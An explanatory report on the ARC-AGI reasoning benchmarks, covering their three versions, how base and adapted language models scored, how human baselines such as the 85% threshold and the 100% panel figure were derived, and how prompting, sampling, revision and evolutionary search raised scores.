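# Fine-tuning and task-specific engineering of base models on ARC and other hard reasoning benchmarks

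## What does ARC test, and how did base models do on it?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now officially called ARC-AGI) is a family of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argued that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. Ordinary people can solve most of the puzzles without training. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, failed nearly all of them for about five years. The strongest models now score about 98% on the first version, 96% on the second and up to 100% on the third.

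That rise came partly from stronger general models and partly from adaptation, meaning any effort to raise a given model's score on the test. Engineers wrote better prompts, generated thousands of answers and kept the best, trained models further on similar puzzles, and built special software around the models. To tell these contributions apart, we need to know how well a model does on ARC before anyone has adapted it.

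### The task

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, the demonstration pairs, and at least one further grid, the test input. In each pair an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and then produce the output for the test input. Here is an invented task, much smaller than a real one, with digits for colours and 0 for the black background:

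```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test
3 0 0      0 0 0        0 2 0      0 0 0        0 0 4      ? ? ?
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0        0 0 0  ->  0 2 0        6 0 0  ->  ? ? ?
0 0 5      3 0 5        0 2 0      0 2 0        0 0 4      ? ? ?
```

The first demonstration alone would fit the rule "copy every coloured cell into the bottom row", but the second doesn't, because its two 2s pile up instead of merging. Both demonstrations fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they hit the floor or another cell, so the right answer to the test has the rows 0 0 0, 0 0 4 and 6 0 4.

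Real ARC grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three demonstrations. The solver gets two attempts per test input. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), an attempt counts only if the whole grid is right, including its size, so a model that infers the rule but miscopies one cell out of 900 gets no credit for that attempt.

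The puzzles need no language and no facts about the world. They draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, which children have by about age four. Every task is also supposed to follow its own logic, so that nobody can prepare for it. The main dispute became whether the tasks met this second requirement.

### Three versions, and who can see the tasks

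Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark and its competitions. The benchmark has three versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | grid puzzles | harder grid puzzles | interactive games |
| Public | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 25 environments |
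| Semi-private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 environments |
| Private | 100 tasks | 120 tasks | 55 environments |

The public tasks are on GitHub, where anyone can read them and where AI developers collect training data. The foundation keeps the private tasks to itself and, in competitions, runs entrants' programs on them on a machine with no internet access. Commercial models can't be tested this way because they run on their owners' computers, so the foundation added a semi-private set for them in mid-2024. It has never published these tasks, but it sends them to companies' servers during testing, so some leakage is possible.

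An ARC score means little unless the evaluation set is named. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the first version's public evaluation tasks were generally easier than its private ones. They also report that four competitions used the same 100 private tasks and gave entrants roughly 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the hidden tasks. Another flaw they list is that the entries to the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private set, mostly by brute-force search through combinations of simple operations rather than by the efficient reasoning the test was meant to reward.

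ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has rules that are harder to find and apply. A task may combine several interacting rules or require a chain of steps, each depending on the result of the one before. In some tasks, the rule depends on context. For example, the solver has to stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines which side. In others, the grid contains a code the solver has to interpret, such as rectangles whose number of holes indicates how to colour other shapes. The designers also matched the three evaluation sets for difficulty, so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. If a task has several test inputs, a solver earns the fraction it gets right, and the final score is the average over tasks (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*).

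ARC-AGI-3 replaces the demonstration pairs with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). At each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

Scoring also changes, from correctness to efficiency. If a good human player needed *h* actions for a level and the AI needed *a*, the AI earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above full marks. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a game of five levels, the last is worth a third of the score, and an agent that completes only the first three can earn at most 40%. A score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not the share of games won,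 since the model may have won many of them using more actions than a good human player needed.

### Two senses of "base model"

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it usually begins by teaching the model to follow instructions. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means further training the model's weights (the numbers it learned in pretraining) on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as polite answers to questions or ARC puzzles. A harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes, runs its code and collects its answers, without changing its weights.

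A base model, in the strict sense, has been through pretraining only. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) uses the term this way and warns against testing such models on reasoning at all. Pretraining rewards the likely continuation of a text, which is not always the correct one. Because textbooks contain worked mistakes, for example, a strict base model given a multiple-choice question may well continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. This is probably less of a problem for ARC than for most tests, since after a series of correctly solved pairs, another correct pair is a likely continuation. Still, a low score from a strict base model leaves some doubt about whether the model was unable to solve the tasks or was just continuing the text in another plausible way.

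Most writing on ARC uses the term more loosely, for a general model before any work aimed at the test. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, "Base LLMs" are standard models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, which answer without extended reasoning but are chat models with a good deal of post-training. Nguyen and Trinh even use "the base model" for Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese reasoning model that its developer trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They mean only that they had not yet fine-tuned it themselves. In the ARC Prize Foundation's measurements, this model already scored 42.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at a high reasoning-effort setting and 22.8% at a low one.

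Whether a base model can reach expert level on ARC depends heavily on which model is taken as the starting point. If it is a strict base model, all later training counts as adaptation, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The top systems on the leaderboard are then base models that their developers brought up to that level, and the answer is close to yes. If the starting point is the finished general model, only the later work of ARC specialists counts as adaptation. For Qwen3.8-27B, that work would start at 42.4%, and how far it can go is a much more open question. Chat models that answer without extended reasoning are poor starting points, since even the latest of them still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, the easiest version, as of March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

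Using the loose sense means assuming that the developer did not target ARC, which outsiders usually cannot check.

### Scores before adaptation

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model in the strict sense. It scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers simply put the puzzle in the prompt. In that year's competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, no entry based on deep learning got above 1%. GPT-4 came in near zero as well, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). For 2024, Chollet and colleagues report the following scores on ARC-AGI-1, all with the same plain prompt and a single answer per test input:

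| Model | Semi-private | Public evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, a reasoning model) | 18% | 21% |

Every model did better on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones. Memorised answers or easier public tasks could explain this. Chance may also play a part, since the semi-private set has only 100 tasks. GPT-4o's 5% is about five solved puzzles, with a standard error of around two percentage points. Chollet and colleagues treated a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, and none of these models had a gap that large.

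Base models improved slowly on ARC, and that slow pace is more informative than any single score. The ARC-AGI-2 paper estimates that developers scaled up their pretrained models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024. Scores on most other benchmarks climbed steeply over that period, but OpenAI's models with plain prompting went from 0% to 5% on ARC. By the end of the period, the best ARC score by any method was about 34%.

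Later versions of the test brought scores back down, even for models that reason at length. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The designers attribute successes at that low level to noise. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best general model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### The argument of June 2024

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a podcast interview of 11 June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet what the low scores showed about language models. Chollet described a language model as a huge store of small programs absorbed from its training data. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits and runs it, but does not write a new one. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models of the time could handle shifts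 of three or five, which are common online, but not nine, although a system that had learned the method could handle any shift equally well.

Chollet argued that ARC puzzles are hard for models only because they are new, since they require very little knowledge and can be solved by short programs. Patel suggested that models struggled because they received the grids as strings of digits and had never learned to see. Chollet replied that a model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks handles small variations of those tasks well, so reading the grids cannot be the obstacle.

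Patel then asked what would follow if the biggest model reached 80% within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would do so, and said he would want to know how if one did. A developer could generate millions of ARC-like puzzles and train on them until some resembled the hidden ones, but the model would still be relying on memory. He would be impressed by 80% from a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test. Patel objected that people also drill for years, and that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra. Chollet agreed that people rely heavily on memory, but said they can also do without it when they meet something new.

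He objected to training on mass-produced puzzles, but not to adaptation itself. He considered it legitimate to let a model write and run code, and he praised the work of Jack Cole, who fine-tuned a small model on each puzzle's demonstration pairs just before answering it, because the model learned something on the spot. Cole's approach also trained on mass-produced puzzles, however.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied within days with an experiment. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) he reported 50% on a sample of public evaluation tasks, with three attempts each, after having GPT-4o write thousands of short programs per puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the demonstrations. He argued that anyone who accepts the result has to give up one of three claims:

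- Modest performance on ARC, say 50%, takes at least a little learning on each puzzle at the time of solving it.
- Picking the best of some 6,000 candidate programs is not what people normally mean by learning.
- Current language models never learn anything while they are running.

Greenblatt abandoned the third claim. Chollet seemed to accept the first, and the second is hard to deny, because 6,000 random Python programs would contain nothing useful. The model's guesses must already be close to the right program, and only the handful of examples in the prompt could have brought them there. Greenblatt called this real but weak learning, far below what people manage, since a better learner would not have needed thousands of tries. He also disagreed with Chollet about the model's vision. GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and he thought some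 of its failures had nothing to do with reasoning.

The argument has weaknesses. The public tasks were on GitHub, so they were probably in GPT-4o's training data. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this explained much of his score, but he had not tested the method on hidden tasks. A commenter also pointed out that using a language model to propose programs for an interpreter to check is close to what Chollet himself had recommended for ARC. That is a fair point. Greenblatt and Chollet both expected a model with search to beat a model alone, but they disagreed about how much credit the model deserved, which can't be determined from a total score.

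Greenblatt also estimated what adaptation might achieve, compared with a typical worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid jobs) who was seeing the puzzles for the first time. He guessed that such workers would score about 70% on the evaluation tasks, though no one had measured this.

| Condition | Outcome on the ARC-AGI-1 test set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers may fine-tune GPT-4o, with $10 million of compute, one year, and under $100 per problem at run time | beats the typical worker | 70% |
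| The same | reaches 85% | 35% |
| A next-generation model with much better vision runs Greenblatt's own method, with minor changes | beats the typical worker | 60% |
| The same | reaches 85% | 30% |
| None | next-generation models that handle images substantially advance performance | 80% |

The fine-tuning in the first two rows includes reinforcement learning. Greenblatt therefore rated a year of expensive work on an existing model only slightly above a better model using the method he had built in six days. He wasn't confident that either would reach 85%, the score required for the ARC competition's grand prize.

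In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, passing the 80% that Chollet had doubted earlier that year. Writing for ARC Prize, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, and said that no amount of extra computing power could have got the same result from GPT-4. The result does not settle Greenblatt's forecasts, which concerned GPT-4o and its direct successors. It also does not meet the condition Chollet set in June, because OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, and could not say how much of the score was due to it.

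## What counts as expert human performance on ARC?

Charts of ARC scores usually show a single entry for humans, but the number behind it has meant different things on different versions of the test. Suppose five people each try the same five puzzles, with these invented results:

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 80% |
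| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 40% |
| Chen | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 40% |
| Dina | | | | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |
| Emil | ✓ | | | | ✓ | 40% |

The average participant scores 48%, and Ana, the strongest, scores 80%. The panel of five scores 100% if a puzzle counts as solved once two members have solved it, even though nobody solved all five puzzles. A model takes the test alone, as Ana did, so its score can be compared with hers or the average, but not with the panel's.

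On real ARC tasks the three bars are also far apart:

| | Average participant | Strong individual | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 60% of public evaluation tasks | 97–98% of private tasks | 99% of public evaluation tasks (at least one solver in about ten) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 53–75%, depending on the tasks and method | no figure | 100% (at least two solvers in about ten) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | wins 42% of attempts at public games | no figure | 100% (at least two solvers in about ten) |

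### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 1,729 online workers

According to Chollet and colleagues, two people attempted the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98% and together solving every task. The higher score became the human entry on the ARC Prize leaderboard, labeled "STEM Grad". Little is known about the two testers, who were probably not chosen at random. Their scores are good evidence that one capable person can solve nearly all the tasks, but they don't show how well most people would do. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proper human baseline for the private tasks.

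*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong et al., 2024) gives the best estimate of average human performance. The researchers recruited 1,729 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and gave each five random tasks from the public training or public evaluation set, so that about ten people tried each task. On the evaluation tasks, workers averaged 60.2% with two attempts, the number ARC allows, and 64.2% with three. Greenblatt's guess of about 70% for such workers was a little high. The training tasks were easier, and workers averaged 76.2% on them with three attempts.

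A second attempt helped people more than it helped the models of the time. It raised the workers' score on the evaluation tasks by about a quarter, but raised the scores of two systems built on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o by only 7% and 9%. People often guessed wrong, noticed the mistake and corrected it. A comparison is therefore badly skewed if it gives the model two attempts and the person one, or the reverse.

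The workers did far better as a panel, with 98.8% of the tasks solved by at least one person and more than 90% by at least three. LeGris and colleagues explain the difference between 60% and 99% by distinguishing performance from competence. The 60% average measures what an online worker typically does for a certain wage, while the panel figure measures whether ordinary people can solve the tasks at all.

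Workers earned $10 for attempting five tasks, plus $1 if they answered one randomly chosen task correctly, so trying hard earned them at most $1 more. About 9% of the wrong answers on evaluation tasks just copied a grid already on the screen, most often the test input. Some of these workers may have misunderstood the task, but others had probably given up.

The 60% also comes from public tasks and the 98% from private ones, which were generally harder. The average worker would probably have scored below 60% on the private tasks, so the gap between the average worker and a strong individual is likely larger than 38 points.

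### Where the 85% threshold came from

ARC Prize offered its 2024 grand prize for a score of 85% on the private tasks, and people often treat that number as the human level. It comes from a 2021 study in which Aysja Johnson and colleagues at New York University tested Mechanical Turk workers on 40 tasks from the public training set. The workers got about 84% right. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2024) warned that this figure probably overestimates human performance on the harder evaluation sets.

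At the launch in June 2024, the organisers described 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. ARC Prize (2024) withdrew the claim a day later because the published studies had covered only the easier training set. The organisers still kept 85% as the threshold. They had considered goals as high as 95 to 100% and called their choice "somewhat arbitrary", but argued that 85% was high enough to count as solving ARC while leaving some room for flaws in the tasks.

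Three months later, LeGris and colleagues found that the average human score on the evaluation tasks was about 25 points below the 85% threshold. The two private testers scored more than ten points above it. The threshold therefore falls between the average participant and a strong individual, and no human measurement on an evaluation set supports it. ARC Prize nevertheless carried it over to ARC-AGI-2, a different, harder test. Its page for the 2026 contest, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, still gives 85% as the objective, although the grand prize will now go to the top score, whatever it is.

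### Why the ARC-AGI-2 panel scored 100%

For the second version of ARC, ARC Prize ran its own human study. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people took part, most of them in San Diego. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. After a survey and a tutorial, they received random tasks from a pool of more than 1,400 candidates, and on average nine or ten people tried each task.

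The designers kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. One third of the tasks had several test inputs, and for these, solving one input was enough at this stage, though Chollet and colleagues report that two testers completed every task in the final evaluation sets. The excluded tasks were too hard for the panel, and the designers suggested, half in jest, that these tasks might one day become "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme".

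This procedure produced the 100% on the leaderboard. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reproduces the entry as it stood in February 2026, with a "Human Panel" at 100% and $17 per task and a comment that at least two of about 400 people had solved each task. The 400 is misleading, since only nine or ten of them saw any given task. More importantly, the panel could only score 100%, because the designers had removed every task that would have lowered its score. The 100% means that the tasks are solvable, which is what the study was meant to ensure. It makes little sense as a target for a single solver, yet Land treated the gap between it and his own system's 72.9% as the room left for improvement.

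The leaderboard's human panel entry did not always show 100%. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, reported a human panel average of 60%, also at $17 per task. The entry kept its name and cost, but its score changed from an average to a check of whether people could solve the tasks. Readers of the leaderboard could have mistaken this change for a large improvement in human performance.

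### How well does the average person do on ARC-AGI-2?

Several estimates of the average are in circulation, and they differ mainly in which tasks they include:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 75% | tasks that passed selection, with results grouped by task |
| 66% | attempts at single test inputs, apparently on tasks that passed selection |
| 62% | all 13,405 attempts at single test inputs, including rejected candidates |
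| 60% | the average on the leaderboard at launch |
| about 53% or lower | semi-private tasks only |

The higher estimates include the public training set, where the designers put the tasks that most people found easy. The lowest estimate is the most relevant for judging models because it covers the semi-private tasks, which determine the official leaderboard scores. It comes from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper showing how many people solved each task. An average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, and dividing by nine or ten testers gives 48 to 53%. This is rough because the number of testers per task varied from two to ten, but it is reasonable to infer that the average participant solved about half of these tasks.

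Even that figure may be slightly flattering, because the designers used the same human results to choose the tasks and to describe how people did on them. With only nine or ten testers, luck plays a part in which tasks survive. Take a task that only one person in nine can solve. The chance that at least two out of nine testers solve it is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.26,

so about a quarter of such tasks would pass. A fresh group of people would do worse on them than the original testers did. Ambiguity is another possible reason for the low average. Some tasks deliberately allow more than one reading of the rule, which is part of the reason for giving two attempts, and a person can miss such a task without having reasoned badly.

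When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that it kept "the same relative ease for humans". The leaderboard's human scores are similar, at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but they are hard to compare because one is an individual's and the other a panel's. Solving times suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is a good deal harder for people too. *ARC-AGI-3* reports average times of about 30 seconds per task on ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 paper puts the second figure at 2.7 minutes, which is still several times longer than 30 seconds.

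The study has no counterpart to the individual who scored 98%, because participants tried far too few test inputs to be scored on a full evaluation set. They averaged about 33 each, out of a pool of 1,848. These figures therefore don't show whether a strong individual would score 80% or 98% on ARC-AGI-2.

### The action-count baseline of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested the third version's games at a centre in San Francisco, again in paid 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants, and later announcements round the number to 500.

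The results for the 25 public games show that a panel's score is a poor measure of how its individual members performed. All 25 games count as solved by humans, so the panel's score is 100%, but people finished only 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, r11l, while only two of 14 finished bp35. The average on the hidden games is probably lower than 42%, since the designers made those games harder for people as well. Players can still score without finishing a game, and in bp35 four more got through eight of the nine levels.

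Because ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by the number of actions used, it needs a human action count as a baseline for each level. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count. It then found a level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. A lucky player could therefore set a baseline that an equally clever but unlucky player could not reach. The foundation switched to the median player's count, using the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beats the baseline on almost every level can make up for one poor level. Together, the changes raised the scores of both people and models by about half a percentage point.

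The median covers only players who completed the level, since a player who got stuck has no action count. The baseline therefore describes the typical finisher, who is better than the typical participant, and the difference grows on late levels, which fewer people reach. The baseline for the last level of bp35 comes from only two players. A score of 100% roughly means that a system completed every game as efficiently as a typical finisher, which is more than the average participant achieved. It does not mean that the system matched the best players, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

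The foundation also records the fewest actions anyone needed on each level and adds these counts to get a "best first-run playthrough". This figure, too, combines results from the panel and may not match any one person's performance, since different people may have done best on different levels.

### What "expert" can mean on a test for untrained people

ARC has no profession whose members count as experts, as physicists do on a test of graduate physics. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the designers avoided tasks that need specialised knowledge and looked for ones that people find easy and AI finds hard. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, no self-reported trait clearly predicted performance, including occupation, programming and mathematics experience, and skill at puzzles, but individuals differed considerably in speed and accuracy. The closest thing to an expert is therefore someone who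 happens to be very good at these puzzles. The only measured examples are the two people who scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

The averages depend a good deal on the testing conditions. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping it after a brief look counted as a failure. With a fixed session length and $5 per solved task, participants could earn most by skipping hard tasks and looking for easy ones. Some participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study did this. The researchers excluded those sessions and attributed the behavior to a misunderstanding of the incentives, although the participants seem to have understood them correctly. The researchers also counted a game as attempted only after more than 30 actions. Both choices tend to raise the human success rate.

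Time limits probably mattered less than players' willingness to continue. Staff asked ARC-AGI-3 players to wrap up after 20 minutes per game and allowed 30 at most, but most people who failed stopped on their own, and half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes. Players also had no scratch pad or code interpreter, which some harnesses give to models. People with better pay per solution, more time and a notebook would presumably score higher, but no one has measured by how much. Mechanical Turk workers and Californians who can spare 90 minutes for a paid test are also not a random sample of the population.

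The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on well-practised people. Nearly all of these figures come from people who were new to the puzzles, while adaptation often means training a model on thousands of similar ones. A person who had worked through the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 would be an expert in the sense used in other fields, but none of these studies tested such people. A heavily adapted model that beats the average participant has therefore had far more practice than the person it is compared with.

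## How far do examples, sampling and search take a model with fixed weights?

An engineer can start adapting a model without changing its weights by improving the prompt, sampling many answers to the same puzzle and choosing among them. Greenblatt did all of this with GPT-4o in June 2024, and later systems added better ways to learn from failed attempts and pick the final answer.

### Greenblatt's method

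Greenblatt didn't ask GPT-4o for the output grid. He asked for a short Python program that would turn any input grid of the puzzle into its output. Nobody can tell whether a guessed grid is right without having the answer, but a computer can run a program on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the known outputs. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes these steps for each puzzle:

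1. Show the grids in several forms. GPT-4o received images, but because it read them poorly, Greenblatt added text that did part of the seeing for it. The text gave every cell a spreadsheet-style coordinate such as B3 and listed the cells of each connected shape. If the input and output had the same size, it also listed the cells that changed.
2. Add few-shot examples, meaning solved puzzles placed in the prompt. Greenblatt wrote out the reasoning for each one by hand, from spotting the rule to coding it. He used one set of examples for puzzles where the grid changes size and another for the rest. A prompt typically ran to 30,000 tokens.
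3. Sample about 5,000 programs.
4. Run them all on the demonstrations.
5. Revise the near misses. Greenblatt took the 12 wrong programs whose outputs came closest, showed GPT-4o the difference between each program's output and the correct one, and sampled about 3,000 corrections. He skipped this step for puzzles that already had at least 32 programs passing every demonstration.
6. Vote. Every program that passes the demonstrations produces a grid for the test input, and the most common grids become the submission.

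Sources give the result as 50%, 43% or 42%. Greenblatt measured 50% on 100 random tasks from the public evaluation set, with three guesses per test input and a standard error of five points. With the two guesses that ARC now allows, the score was 48%. The other two figures come from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, which lists 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one. Greenblatt had said he would submit a version that drew fewer samples, and the leaderboard capped each entry's costs at $10,000. Fewer samples, one fewer guess and chance can together explain the drop from 50%.

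The 43% score is the most useful of the three because it comes from unpublished tasks. Plain GPT-4o scored 5% on them, so the method added 38 points. The score also largely removes the concern that GPT-4o had memorised the public tasks, since memorisation should have produced a lower score on the unpublished tasks than on the public ones. The program that won the 2020 competition dropped in this way, from 39% on the public tasks to 17% on the semi-private ones.

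### What each part added

Greenblatt measured several versions on his 100 public tasks, with three guesses each:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with images and a simple text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, with shapes and changed cells listed | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

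With the best prompt and no revision, each doubling of the number of sampled programs added about three percentage points. At that rate, matching the five-point gain from better prompting would take many more programs. Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt would have needed 43,000 programs to reach 37%.

Revision contributed most. It added 13 points for about 3,000 extra programs, while the same number of fresh programs would have added only about two. It repaired about a fifth of the unsolved puzzles on both the easy training tasks and the harder evaluation tasks. GPT-4o's program was often nearly right but contained a small error, such as being off by one cell, which the model could correct when shown the result.

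### Finding a right answer and picking it out

The usual measure of what sampling can achieve is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each sample has a chance *p* of being right, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In practice *p* is unknown. Researchers therefore draw a larger number *n* of samples, count the *c* right ones, and use the estimator

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

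where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* samples that contain no right answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them right, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Simply putting the observed 2/10 into the first formula would give 0.67, and that shortcut is too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the average over its puzzles.

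The first formula also suggests why each doubling of the number of samples raises the score by a similar amount. If GPT-4o gets a puzzle right once in 1,000 tries, 5,000 samples are almost certain to include a correct program, but if it gets the puzzle right once in 100,000 tries, the chance is only 5%. Each doubling therefore mainly adds puzzles that were slightly too hard to solve with half as many samples. If puzzles are spread evenly across these levels of difficulty, each doubling adds about the same number. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since the score would pass 100%.

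Pass@*k* counts a puzzle as solved if any of *k* sampled answers is right, but an ARC solver has to choose two answers to submit without knowing which is right. ARC's scoring is also called pass@2, which can mislead, because a system may draw thousands of samples before submitting its two. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a right answer, but it also adds wrong answers that look plausible. Greenblatt's method uses the demonstrations to filter out most of these, then a vote to choose among the remaining answers.

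### Berman: evolving programs, then instructions

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, turned Greenblatt's single round of revision into several. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he describes having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a first generation of Python programs, selecting the best as parents, and asking the model to improve them. The process ran for up to four generations and 500 programs per puzzle. The feedback again came from the demonstrations. He ranked programs by how many demonstration grids they got completely right, then by how many individual cells they got right in the others.

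This kind of selection can discard useful ideas. Suppose 30 programs solve the first two demonstrations and one program solves only the third. The top ten will all come from the group of 30, so the only program that solves the third demonstration is dropped. Berman therefore also ran a second track, in which the prompt combined several parents, including, for each demonstration, at least one that had solved it.

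The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, against 14% for the same model on its own, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). This gap may slightly overstate the system's benefit. The model on its own had only one guess, and its score may come from an earlier version than the one Berman used, because ARC Prize had already listed the 14% when the leaderboard opened. On the public evaluation tasks, Chollet and colleagues report 58.5% for the system, close to the average online worker's 60%.

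It is less clear that the evolution itself was responsible. Berman compared one generation of 200 programs with four generations of 50, using 60 training tasks. The single generation solved 42 tasks and the four generations solved 45, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

For ARC-AGI-2, Berman kept the evolutionary search but replaced Python programs with plain English instructions, written by xAI's reasoning model Grok 4. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains that many of the new rules would have required long, brittle programs. A second instance of Grok 4 followed the instructions on each demonstration input, and the system scored the resulting grids. This feedback is less reliable than running code, since a wrong grid can come from bad instructions or from mistakes in following good ones. It is also expensive, and the system tried at most 40 sets of instructions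 per puzzle: 30 initial ones, five revisions of the best, and five that combined several parents.

Berman's system, built on Grok 4, reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Berman reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score by any plain language model at the time was 16%, so the system gained at least 13 points over plain Grok 4.

### Poetiq and Imbue: the same loop on stronger models

In late 2025 the company Poetiq built a system that runs Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the model proposes a solution, receives feedback, and checks its own answer before the system submits it. The solutions are code, so some of the feedback comes from running them. The system chooses the answer that its attempts agree on.

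ARC Prize (2025) verified the result on ARC-AGI-2. Plain Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and Poetiq's system scored 54% at $31. The loop added 23 points at about 38 times the cost and brought the model to roughly the level of the average participant in the human study. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2025* that such loops were still domain-specific and worked only if the underlying model already had enough knowledge of the domain.

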